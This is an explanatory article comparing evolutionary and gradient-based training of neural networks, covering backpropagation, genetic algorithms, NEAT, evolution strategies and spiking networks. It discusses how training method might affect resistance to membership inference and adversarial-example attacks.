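# Evolutionary and gradient-based training of neural networks, and how each affects resistance to attacks

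## How the two ways of training differ, and what attackers try to do

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal. It consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The network's architecture is the layout of its units and connections. Training is the search for weights that produce good outputs.

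Almost every network in use today got its weights from gradient-based training, which uses derivatives to work out how each weight should change. Evolutionary training makes many variants of a network, scores each one, and builds the next variants from those that scored well, without using derivatives. Both methods produce a network with fixed weights, and attackers can target either kind in the same ways. They can try to find out whose records were used in training, or alter an input slightly so that the network gets it wrong. A small body of research compares how well the two kinds of network resist these attacks.

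### Loss, test data and the generalization gap

Training starts from a set of examples, the training data, each of which usually pairs an input with its correct answer, such as a chest X-ray with a diagnosis. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and training aims to reduce it. Users care more about accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but accuracy works poorly for gradient-based training because a tiny change to one weight usually changes the loss slightly and doesn't change accuracy at all.

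A low loss on the training data doesn't prove much, since a network could reach it by storing the answers. Developers therefore set aside some examples, the test data, and use them only to check the result. The generalization gap is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on unseen data. A network that gets 99% of its training examples right and 80% of its test examples has a gap of 19 percentage points. A network with a large gap is overfitted, meaning that its weights reflect details and noise peculiar to the training examples as well as the general pattern. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, set the threshold for overfitting at 10 points and call even that permissive. The gap matters for security because an attacker can look for the same difference between training and unseen data from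 outside the network.

### One weight, trained twice

The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and outputs *w* times its input. Suppose the training data contain one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6, so the best weight is 3. The loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². Training starts at *w* = 1, where the output is 2 and the loss is 16.

The derivative of this loss with respect to *w* is 4(2*w* − 6), which is −16 at the starting point. The minus sign means that the loss falls as *w* rises, and the size of the number is the steepness. Gradient descent moves the weight downhill by a small fraction of the derivative. With a fraction of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. At 1.8 the derivative is −9.6, so the next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps get shorter as the weight approaches 3.

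A real network may have millions or billions of weights. The gradient is the full list of derivatives, one for each weight, and backpropagation is the algorithm that computes it. Suppose we add a second weight *v* after the first, so that the output is *v* × *w* × 2, and start both weights at 1. The output is again 2, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. Backpropagation starts from that number and works towards the input. The derivative for *v* is −8 times the value that *v* multiplied, which was 2, so it is −16. For *w*, the algorithm carries the −8 back through *v*, which multiplies it by 1, and then multiplies by *w*'s input, 2, which also gives −16. The algorithm reuses numbers from each layer to compute the derivatives for the layer before it, so one backward pass yields every derivative in the network.

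Evolutionary training only needs to run the network, without computing a slope. In the earlier example of a single weight at *w* = 1, adding random numbers to the weight might produce three variants at 0.6, 1.3 and 1.9, with losses of 23.04, 11.56 and 4.84. Each variant receives a fitness, a single score for its performance, which here can be the loss with its sign reversed. The variant at 1.9 has the best fitness and becomes the parent of the next batch. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the loop: choose parents by fitness, vary them by mutation or recombination, pick survivors from parents and offspring together, and repeat until a stopping rule applies.

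The two methods work about equally well with one weight, but they differ more as networks grow. In a network with a million weights, one backward pass gives a million derivatives, each showing which way to move one weight. In evolutionary training, testing a candidate network gives only one score, however many weights it has, and that score doesn't show which of the million changes helped. This is a severe handicap, but *Neuroevolution in Deep Neural Networks (2020)*, a survey, describes a genetic algorithm that evolved networks with more than four million weights.

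Evolutionary training has the advantage of working without gradients. *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of sequential decision tasks, where no gradient is available and researchers have evolved weights for decades. Spiking neural networks pose a similar difficulty because their units send discrete pulses over time, and a pulse that either occurs or doesn't has no usable derivative. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Characterizing Privacy Leakage in Spiking Neural Networks*, explain that gradient-based training has to replace the derivative with a smooth substitute, while an evolutionary method can score the network as it is.

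The training method might also affect privacy, because the two kinds of feedback use each training record differently. In gradient descent, each record contributes its own derivative for every weight, while in evolution it contributes only its share of a candidate's total score. An evolved network might therefore carry less trace of any one record, but this difference alone doesn't establish that it does.

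Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that evolving weights by random mutation becomes equivalent, as the mutations get very small, to gradient descent with random noise. Averaged over many independent runs, the noise drops out and plain gradient descent remains. In their simulations, the match also held for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. If an evolved network turns out to be harder to attack, training without derivatives is therefore a weak explanation, and the cause may instead be the noise, large mutations, or a run that stopped before the network had fitted its data closely.

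### Three things called neuroevolution

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to find a network's weights, its architecture or both. The term doesn't specify which, but the difference is crucial when comparing training methods. *Towards the Evolution of Multi-Layered Neural Networks* (2017) sorts the literature by which of these is evolved, and recent work such as *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) still uses the term broadly.

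Some researchers fix the architecture and evolve only the weights, as in the genetic algorithm that evolved four million weights. Others evolve the architecture and leave the weights to backpropagation. Gradient descent trains each candidate architecture, and the trained network's performance becomes that architecture's fitness. *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* used this method for image classifiers and reached results comparable with the best of its time. A third group evolves weights and architecture together. The best-known method of this kind is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), from 2002. Another is EONS (Evolutionary Optimization for Neuromorphic Systems), which Moshruba and Parsa describe as a way to design and train spiking networks.

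Only studies that evolve the weights, alone or along with the architecture, can test whether training without gradients changes vulnerability. If a study evolves only the architecture and trains the weights by backpropagation, the network is still gradient-trained, and if it resists attacks well, that is evidence about its architecture. When a study evolves both, the network may end up with a different architecture from the gradient-trained network it is compared with, so either the architecture or the training method could explain a difference in vulnerability.

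### Finding out whose records a model used

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. Learning that alone can be enough to do harm. Jebreel and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on data from patients with HIV or cancer, where an attacker who learns that someone's record was used also learns that person's diagnosis.

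In the classic medical case, from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues took 67,330 records of hospital stays in Texas, with details such as diagnosis, age and length of stay, and gave 10,000 of them to Google's commercial prediction service. The service built a model to predict which of the 100 most common procedures a patient had undergone. The model was right for about 66% of the training records and 51% of unseen ones. Google did not disclose what type of model it was, so it may not have been a neural network.

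The researchers then trained imitation models on other records to learn how a model's outputs differ between training records and outside records. They looked for the same difference in the outputs of Google's model. They tested the attack on equal numbers of training and outside records, so random guessing would be right half the time. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack flagged as training records had been in the training data. For over 20 procedures, more than 85% had.

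Researchers dispute whether this shows a real danger. Shokri and colleagues concluded that such attacks can put health data at risk. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) rejects that inference because the Texas records cover hospital patients in general, so membership reveals only that a person went to hospital. Testing on an even mix of members and non-members also makes the attack look more accurate than it would be in practice, because most people whom an attacker might check are not in the training data. Under the correction that Jebreel and colleagues apply, if 70% of the people an attack flags as members are flagged correctly on an even mix, only about 21% would be flagged correctly if one candidate in ten were a member. Nemecek (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, reports "limited but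 measurable" leakage in preliminary work on language models for clinical use.

This dispute matters less for a comparison of training methods than it would for a hospital. Even a weak attack can still be used to compare two networks, provided that it has a measurable effect on at least one of them.

### Fooling a model with an altered image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The picture looks the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled it a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

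Training uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each weight. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each pixel, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size *m*, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per number, the sum shifts by about 10.5, even though no viewer would notice the changes.

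Medical models have the same weakness. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked a network that classifies chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Changing each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range reduced the network's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. They used only 150 test images, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but 27 points is much more than chance would explain.

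Gradient-based training can't be the only source of adversarial examples, because untrained networks can have them too. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, with random weights. They proved that for a given input, with probability of at least 95%, a single small gradient step on the input flips the network's answer. The proof assumes smooth units, a fixed number of layers, and a width that does not increase too much from one layer to the next. Evolved weights may still turn out more or less resistant to attack than backpropagated ones, but they shouldn't be presumed safe.

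### What the attacker can see

The panda attack requires the network's weights, while the Texas attack required only its outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks partly by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are closer to everyday conditions, while white-box attacks test a network against the worst case.

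For membership inference, white-box knowledge has to mean access to the model's architecture and weights. NIST also counts the training data as white-box knowledge, but an attacker who has that data has nothing left to infer.

White-box attacks are still possible against a network trained by evolution. If the network's units are smooth, anyone with the weights can use backpropagation to compute derivatives with respect to every pixel, even if its training used none.

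### The question in precise form

With data, architecture and accuracy held equal, does the method that found the weights change how well attacks work?

An experiment gives some reason to ask the question. In *Are Neuromorphic Architectures Inherently Privacy-preserving?*, Moshruba, Alouani and Parsa (2024) ran membership inference on spiking networks and measured the attack AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record, which is 0.5 by chance. On a small data set of iris flowers and another of breast cancer cases, the AUC was 0.50 for evolved networks, compared with 0.57 (iris) and 0.55 (breast cancer) for gradient-trained ones. Those gaps are small and would be hard to interpret without the three conditions.

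Data have to match because the task affects leakage: Shokri and colleagues found that models with fewer output classes leak less about their training records. Architecture has to match because methods such as EONS can change it during training. Accuracy has to match too, though this is the easiest condition to overlook. A network that gives the same answer to every input is useless, but it reveals almost nothing about its training data, and no altered image will change its answer. For the same reason, an evolved network that has learned less than a gradient-trained one will look safer.

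Evolved and gradient-trained networks should be compared at equal accuracy on unseen data. Matching their accuracy on the training data too would make their generalization gaps equal, and if evolution does protect a network, it may do so through a smaller gap.

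## Training a network by evolution, step by step

An evolved network's fit to its training data depends on the evolutionary algorithm and on settings such as the number of candidates and the size of the mutations. Poor settings can leave the network half-trained, which makes a comparison with a gradient-trained network unfair. Two of the most prominent algorithms are the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, and the evolution strategy, which keeps one parent and adjusts it slightly after each round of scoring.

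### The genetic algorithm

For a network with a fixed architecture, the steps are these.

1. Encode each candidate as a list of its weights, and fill the first population with random lists.
2. Measure each candidate's fitness by running the network on the task.
3. Select parents. Truncation selection takes the top scorers and discards the rest. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them, which leaves weaker candidates some chance.
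4. Cross over pairs of parents by taking some weights from one and the rest from the other.
5. Mutate the offspring by adding a small random number to their weights.
6. Replace the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2, until the best fitness is high enough or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose two parents have the weights (1.2, 0.4, −0.7) and (0.9, −0.1, 0.5). If a coin toss decides which parent supplies each weight, their offspring might have the weights (1.2, −0.1, 0.5), and mutation might change these to (1.21, −0.13, 0.52). *The Basics*, a chapter of the neuroevolution textbook by Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), describes several other ways to select and cross over, but the loop stays the same.

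*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a genetic algorithm without step 4 to train networks with more than four million weights to play Atari video games from the screen image. In a population of about 1,000, the top scorers became parents. The next generation consisted of mutated copies of these parents, plus one unchanged copy of the best network. Keeping that copy, known as elitism, preserves the best network unless noise in the scores hides which one is best. The genetic algorithm did better than each of two gradient-based methods and an evolution strategy on 6 of 13 games.

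Such and colleagues left out crossover for simplicity, but crossover also has a known weakness on neural networks, because the same network can be encoded in several ways. Suppose three hidden units, the units between input and output, do jobs A, B and C in one network, and C, B and A in another. Crossing the two can produce C, B, C, which has lost job A. Three units have 6 possible orders, and ten units have more than 3.6 million. The problem gets worse when the parents also have different numbers of units and connections.

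### How NEAT evolves networks of different shapes

NEAT evolves weights and architecture together, so it has to cross over networks with different structures. Stanley and Miikkulainen solved this in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002) by recording the ancestry of each connection. They encode a network as a list of connections. Each entry holds the two units it joins, its weight, whether it is active, and a historical marker called an innovation number. A new connection gets the next unused number, and all its descendants keep it. If the same structural change happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number.

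Two kinds of mutation add structure. One connects two units that weren't connected before. The other disables an existing connection and puts a new unit in its place. The connection into the new unit has a weight of 1 and the connection out of it has the old weight, so the network's behavior changes only a little at first. When two networks cross over, NEAT lines up the connections that share a number and takes each one from either parent at random. Connections that appear in only one parent come from the fitter parent.

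New structure usually lowers fitness at first, because its weights haven't had time to adjust, and ordinary selection would eliminate it within a generation or so. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species of similar networks, which compete mainly among themselves. It measures the distance between two networks as

δ = *c*₁*E*/*N* + *c*₂*D*/*N* + *c*₃*W*

Here *E* is the number of connections in one network that are newer than any in the other, *D* is the number of other unmatched connections, and *W* is the average weight difference between matching connections. *N* is the length of the longer list, or 1 if both lists have fewer than 20 entries. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set *c*₁ and *c*₂ to 1, *c*₃ to 0.4, and the maximum distance between compatible networks to 3. Two small networks with *E* = 1, *D* = 2 and *W* = 0.5 are at a distance of 1 + 2 + 0.2 =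 3.2, so they belong to different species.

NEAT also divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, then gives each species offspring in proportion to its members' total divided fitness. Suppose one species has 30 networks with a fitness of 60 each, and another has 5 networks with a fitness of 20 each. After the division, the totals are 60 and 20, so the smaller species gets about 9 of the next 35 offspring. Without the division, the totals would be 1,800 and 100, and it would get about 2.

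The first generation has no hidden units, only connections from inputs to outputs. Evolution therefore starts with few weights to search, and selection keeps added structure only if it improves fitness.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them and retesting it on a task in which a network balances two poles on a moving cart. Crossover helped, but starting with small networks and growing them helped far more. The full method needed 3,600 evaluations on average, compared with 5,557 without crossover. It needed 23,033 when the first generation had random structures, and 25,600 when it also had no species. With a fixed structure of ten hidden units, it failed in 80% of runs and took 30,239 evaluations in the others.

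The resulting networks can be tiny, averaging about seven active connections on a simple logic problem. A network that small can store very little about individual records, however it was trained, so anyone studying NEAT or EONS can easily mistake an effect of network size for an effect of the training method.

### The evolution strategy

An evolution strategy (ES) uses every candidate's score, good or bad, to estimate which way to move a single parent network, whereas a genetic algorithm discards the poor candidates and the information in their scores. The version below comes from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017).

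1. Start with a parent network whose weights form the list θ.
2. Draw *n* lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε*ₙ*, with one number per weight. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Score the *n* candidates whose weights are θ + σε₁, θ + σε₂ and so on. The mutation size σ sets how far they lie from the parent.
4. Multiply each list ε by its candidate's score, average the results, and divide by σ.
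5. Multiply that average by a small step size α and add it to θ.
6. Go back to step 2 with new random lists.

Step 4 estimates a gradient, although no step takes a derivative of the fitness *f*. ES improves the average fitness of the candidates around a network θ, rather than the fitness *f*(θ) of that network alone. This average is called the smoothed objective and is written E[*f*(θ + σε)], where E[…] is an average over random draws of ε.

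To see where the formula comes from, take a single weight. A candidate's weight *x* = θ + σε follows a bell curve centered on θ, with density *p*(*x*) proportional to exp(−(*x* − θ)²/2σ²). The smoothed objective is the integral of *f*(*x*)*p*(*x*) over all *x*. Moving θ shifts the bell curve but leaves *f*(*x*) alone, so only *p* needs a derivative. That derivative is *p*(*x*) × (*x* − θ)/σ², and since *x* − θ = σε, it equals *p*(*x*) × ε/σ. Putting this back into the integral gives

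gradient of E[*f*(θ + σε)] = E[*f*(θ + σε) ε]/σ

With many weights, the same formula holds for each one. Step 4 replaces the exact average on the right with an average over *n* candidates.

For example, the fitness *f*(θ) = −(θ − 3)² is highest at θ = 3. If the search starts at θ = 0 with σ = 0.1 and draws ε = 1, the candidate at θ = 0.1 scores −(0.1 − 3)² = −8.41. It contributes −8.41 × 1/0.1 = −84.1 to the gradient estimate, which would move θ away from 3. The mirrored draw, ε = −1, gives a candidate at θ = −0.1 that scores −9.61 and contributes −9.61 × (−1)/0.1 = 96.1. The average of the two contributions is 6, which equals the true gradient at θ = 0, −2(0 − 3).

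The single estimate was so poor because both scores contain a large shared part, about −9, that carries no information about direction. Subtracting the scores in a mirrored pair cancels the shared part and leaves a difference of 1.2. The estimate still depends on the random draw ε. In this example a pair gives 6ε², which is 1.5 for ε = 0.5 and 24 for ε = 2. Over many draws ε² averages 1, so the estimate averages 6.

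Smoothing also lets ES train on scores that change in jumps. Suppose the fitness is 0 when a weight θ is below 1 and 1 when it is above 1. At θ = 0 the slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move θ. With σ = 1, about 16% of the candidates sampled around θ = 0 land above 1, and raising θ increases that share, so the smoothed objective has a slope of about 0.24. This example doesn't show whether smoothing also makes the finished network more robust.

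### What extra weights cost

With more weights, there are more directions in which a random perturbation can be wrong. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient measures the damage: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For *n* random directions and *d* weights, it is about

cosine ≈ √(*n*/(*n* + *d*))

The derivation assumes that fitness is linear near the parent. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, and let *z* be the component of a perturbation ε along it. Each mirrored pair measures *z*, so the estimate is the average of *z*ε over the *n* pairs. Along the gradient, this is the average of *z*², which is about 1. In each of the other *d* − 1 directions, it is the average of *n* random products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its variance is 1/*n*. The squared length of the combined error is therefore about *d*/*n*. The correct part of the estimate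 has length about 1 and the whole estimate has length about √(1 + *d*/*n*), so dividing the first length by the second gives the formula.

With 30 directions and 1,000 weights, the cosine is √(30/1,030), or about 0.17. With 30 directions and a billion weights, it is about 0.00017. A small step of a given length then improves the fitness about 1/5,800 as much as the same step along the true gradient. Raising the cosine back to 0.17 would require 30 million directions.

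More exact scoring doesn't remove this problem. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that even when the slope along one random direction is known exactly, the variance of the estimate is *d* − 1 times the squared length of the gradient. The cosine formula is less accurate when *n* is very small. For a single direction, *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) gives an average cosine of √(2/(π*d*)), or about 0.8/√*d*, while the formula gives about 1/√*d*. By 30 directions, the difference is under 1%.

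Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured the effect on a real network in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained 3,274,634 weights to recognize the handwritten digits of the MNIST image collection, and compared the ES estimate with the backpropagation gradient at each update. With 10,000 candidates, the correlation between the two, which is close to the cosine here, averaged 3.9%. Reaching 20% took about 274,000 candidates. The formula gives 5.5% and 28% if every candidate has its own direction, and 3.9% and 20% if the candidates come in mirrored pairs, which halves the number of directions. Zhang and colleagues don't mention pairs, so the close match is suggestive but not a strict test of the formula.

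A correlation of 3.9% was enough for the evolved network to learn the task fairly well. After 2,000 updates it got 96.99% of test images right, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. The random errors partly cancel from one update to the next, while the small correct part adds up. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to ordinary gradients until they had the same correlation, accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as it did under ES. This fits Whitelam and colleagues' proof that evolution with very small mutations is equivalent to noisy gradient descent, and extends the evidence to a network with millions of weights.

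Training can also be easier than the number of weights suggests. Salimans and colleagues describe a linear model that receives every input twice. It has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and ES makes the same progress with σ and the step size halved. Many of the random errors in a large network may likewise fall in directions that hardly affect its outputs.

### Choosing the settings

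A larger population reduces the random error in each update. When Zhang and colleagues evolved a smaller network with 28,938 weights, accuracy levelled off at about 98.7% with 10,000 candidates per update, even after twice as many updates. With 50,000 candidates, it reached 99%. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) separates this random error from the systematic error caused by smoothing, which remains at any population size. Its convergence result also allows larger steps as the population grows, up to a limit that depends on how sharply the loss curves.

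The mutation size σ controls the systematic error. If σ is too large, the candidates land so far from the parent that their scores are a poor guide to the slope at the parent. If it is too small, their scores may not differ at all. In the example of the jump at 1, a σ of 0.1 would put the jump ten standard deviations away, and practically no candidate would reach it. Larger networks need a smaller σ because the typical length of a perturbation is σ√*d*. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proved that for a broad class of fitness functions, the ES update approaches the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*.

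Zhang and colleagues used a σ of 0.002 on the digits and expected noisier tasks to need a larger one. Some algorithms adjust σ during the run. PGPE, for instance, adapts a separate σ for each weight, and CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns which weights to vary together. CMA-ES needs a table with an entry for every pair of weights, so Risi and colleagues recommend it for fewer than a thousand weights and consider it usable up to about 10,000.

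Crossover clearly helps in NEAT, which uses historical markers to match corresponding genes between parents. ES does not need crossover, and the genetic algorithm that trained a four-million-weight network did not use it. Mirrored pairs use two evaluations to explore one direction, but this is usually worthwhile because subtracting one score from the other cancels the part that all candidates share.

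Many implementations replace raw scores with ranks. In a population of 101, the worst candidate gets −0.50, the next −0.49, and so on up to 0.50 for the best. Suppose five candidates score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000. The last would determine almost the whole update if raw scores were used, but with ranks it counts only twice as much as the runner-up. This helps when the high score was due to luck. Risi and colleagues found ranking less useful when the same weights always get the same score, and warn that it can slow the search in that case.

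Measuring fitness on all the training data is exact but takes a lot of computation, so most large runs score candidates on a batch, a small random sample. When Zhang and colleagues switched from giving every candidate in a round the same 50 images to giving each candidate its own sample, accuracy rose from 96.99% to 97.44%, probably because each update then drew on far more of the training set. This choice also affects which records can influence an update. A shared batch limits them to 50 images. If 10,000 candidates each get their own 50, they make 500,000 draws from about 60,000 images, so nearly every image influences every update, though only slightly. In a genetic algorithm, separate samples also create a risk that a candidate is selected because its images were easy.

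### How a failing run looks

When evolution stagnates, the best fitness stays flat over many generations. The spread of scores within a generation helps to explain why. If nearly all candidates score the same, the mutations aren't changing anything that the fitness measures. Salimans and colleagues had this problem on some Atari games, where the perturbed networks tended to choose one action whatever was on the screen. They fixed it in most games by rescaling the signals inside the network so that small changes in the image had more effect. If scores vary widely but no candidate beats the parent, the mutations may be too large, or the population may have reached a local optimum, where every small change lowers fitness. In NEAT, a species that hasn't improved for 15 generations can't reproduce, and if the whole population hasn't improved for more than 20, only the two best species can.

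When a population loses diversity, its candidates' weights or structures become nearly identical. Stagnation often follows, since crossing over near-copies produces more near-copies. When Stanley and Miikkulainen removed species from NEAT, the population settled within 10 generations on whichever structure had happened to do best at the start, typically one with about five hidden units. Smaller networks would have improved faster, but they disappeared before they could. An ES with a fixed σ can't lose diversity this way, because it draws new candidates with the same spread every generation, although they all surround a single parent.

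If fitness is noisy, the same network's score varies from run to run, and the winner of one generation often does poorly in the next. To deal with this, Such and colleagues replayed the top 10 candidates of each generation in 30 more games before choosing which one to preserve. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, the next chapter of the same textbook, describes a simulated robot that walks over random terrain. Evolving it on single trials gave an average score of 220 to 230 in later tests. Scoring each candidate on the average of 16 trials raised that to over 300 but took 16 times as much computation per candidate.

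That comparison doesn't show that repeated trials are the best use of the extra computation. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) finds that, for methods that estimate a gradient, as ES does, scoring a new random direction helps more than scoring an old one again. A new direction reduces both the noise in the scores and the error from having too few directions.

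ES can also move the weights far from their starting values without the network learning anything. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) calculates how far they move when all differences in score are noise. If the scores are standardized and the update leaves out the division by σ, the average squared distance from the starting weights after *T* updates is α²*Td*/*n*. With a million weights, 30 candidates and a step size of 0.001, a thousand updates move the weights a distance of about 5.8. The distance moved is therefore a poor measure of how much the network has learned from its training data.

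Training is overfitting to the fitness set if fitness keeps rising while the score on test data levels off or falls. On a harder version of the pole task, Stanley and Miikkulainen tested the leading network from 625 new starting positions and accepted it only if it succeeded from at least 200. Using such a test to choose which network to keep gradually makes the test less useful, so a later privacy or robustness test needs fresh data.

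*The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* reports the training and test accuracy of one small network trained on the MNIST digits by backpropagation and by four evolutionary methods. Each evolutionary method used a population of 101 and was run once.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.9 |
| CMA-ES | 98.4% | 98.1% | 0.3 |
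| PGPE | 98.5% | 98.0% | 0.5 |
| ES with fixed σ | 96.0% | 96.2% | −0.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | 82.1% | 82.4% | −0.3 |

Every evolved network had a smaller gap and lower accuracy than the backpropagated one. An attack that relies on the gap would probably do worse against the genetic algorithm's network, but that network gets more than one digit in six wrong. CMA-ES comes closest to a fair comparison, since its network had a third of the backpropagated network's gap and was 0.8 points less accurate. Stopping backpropagation early might have given a similar result, and differences of a few tenths of a point in one run may be due to chance.

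### Cost compared with backpropagation

Leaving out the backward pass cuts the computation for each run of the network by about two thirds, according to Salimans and colleagues. Computing one gradient with backpropagation therefore takes about as much computation as scoring three candidates. In the digit experiment, ES scored 10,000 candidates per update on the same images that gradient descent used once, so it did roughly 3,300 times as much computation and still finished 1.7 points behind. The disadvantage is much smaller on tasks where the gradient is a noisy estimate. On most Atari games, Salimans and colleagues used 3 to 10 times as much game data to match the final performance of a gradient-based method.

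Evolution can use less memory than backpropagation, which has to store each unit's output until the backward pass has used it. An evolutionary method can discard each layer's outputs once the next layer has used them. A simple implementation loses much of this advantage because it builds a separate copy of the weights for every candidate. Graphics processors, which train most large networks, then spend much of their time moving weights instead of calculating.

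Sarkar and colleagues reduced this burden with EGGROLL, which builds each perturbation from much smaller lists of random numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an ordinary perturbation has 16.8 million random numbers. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one list of 4,096 numbers for the inputs and another for the outputs, then multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, so it needs only 8,192 random numbers. Although this restricts each perturbation to a very limited set of patterns, the average over many candidates is not restricted in the same way. For models with a billion weights and large populations, training was about a hundred times faster than with ordinary ES and ran at up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it. This made it possible to use populations of more than a million and to experiment on language models with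 them.

Evolution's clearest advantage is that machines sharing the work of training have less data to exchange. In gradient-based training, they exchange gradients, which contain one number per weight. In ES, they exchange only scores, because each machine can recreate every perturbation from a shared random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 11 hours on 18 processor cores, and in 10 minutes on 1,440. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues also used seeds to store networks, recording each one as the list of seeds behind its mutations, which made it 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller.

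Adding up the perturbations still takes time. With 10,000 candidates and 3.3 million weights, it took Zhang and colleagues about 90 seconds per update on one processor. When they changed at most 5,000 weights in each candidate and raised the number of candidates to 50,000, accuracy stayed the same and the addition took 1.4 seconds.

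## Spiking networks, low-precision networks and controllers

Evolution usually needs many more runs of a network than backpropagation does, so it makes sense mainly where gradients are missing or poor, or where a run takes very little computation. The choice also depends on whether the task gives feedback on single answers or only a final score, how many weights the network has, and how long it takes to score one candidate. For example, a population of 500 evolved for 100 generations needs 50,000 evaluations, which take about eight minutes on one processor if each lasts a hundredth of a second, and 35 days if each lasts a minute.

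Small spiking networks, networks with integer weights, and controllers for games and robots are the usual candidates for evolution.

### The spiking neuron

The most common unit in a spiking network is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has an internal level, the membrane potential, which rises with incoming pulses and leaks away between them. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse of its own, called a spike, and the potential drops. In the version that Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021) give in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, the potential *U* at time step *t* is

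*U*[*t*] = *βU*[*t* − 1] + *WX*[*t*] − *θS*[*t* − 1]

Here *X* is the input, *W* is its weight, and *β* is the share of the potential that remains after one step. The output *S* is 1 if *U* is above the threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. The last term therefore lowers the potential by *θ* in the step after a spike.

Suppose *β* is 0.9, *W* is 0.5, *θ* is 1, and the input is 1 at every step. The potential rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and then to 1.355, so the neuron fires at the third step. At the fourth step the potential is 0.9 × 1.355 + 0.5 − 1, or about 0.72. At the fifth it reaches about 1.15, and the neuron fires again.

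Over the first three steps, any weight between about 0.37 and 0.53 gives the same output, two silent steps and then a spike. Within that range, the derivative of the output with respect to *W* is therefore zero. At the ends of the range the output jumps, so it has no derivative there. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along each path from the loss back to a weight, so a single zero on a path makes that path's contribution to the gradient zero.

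The same flat stretches affect evolution, since raising *W* from 0.5 to 0.51 leaves the score unchanged. But a mutation to 0.54 moves the first spike to the second step, which can change the score. Mutations therefore have to be large enough to move some spikes.

### Surrogate gradients

Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, describe the usual way to train such networks with gradients. The network runs with real spikes, but the backward pass replaces the derivative of the threshold with a smooth stand-in, the surrogate gradient. One common choice, which *Spiking Decision Transformers* (2025) lists among others, is

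1/(1 + 10|*U* − *θ*|)²

In the example, this gives 0.03 at the first step, 0.44 at the second and 0.05 at the third. The second step gets most of the weight because the potential was just short of the threshold, and a slightly larger *W* would have made the neuron fire. Another common choice falls to zero once the potential is more than 0.1 from the threshold. With that choice, a neuron that always stays far below its threshold gets no signal and stops learning. Eshraghian and colleagues often fix this by lowering the threshold.

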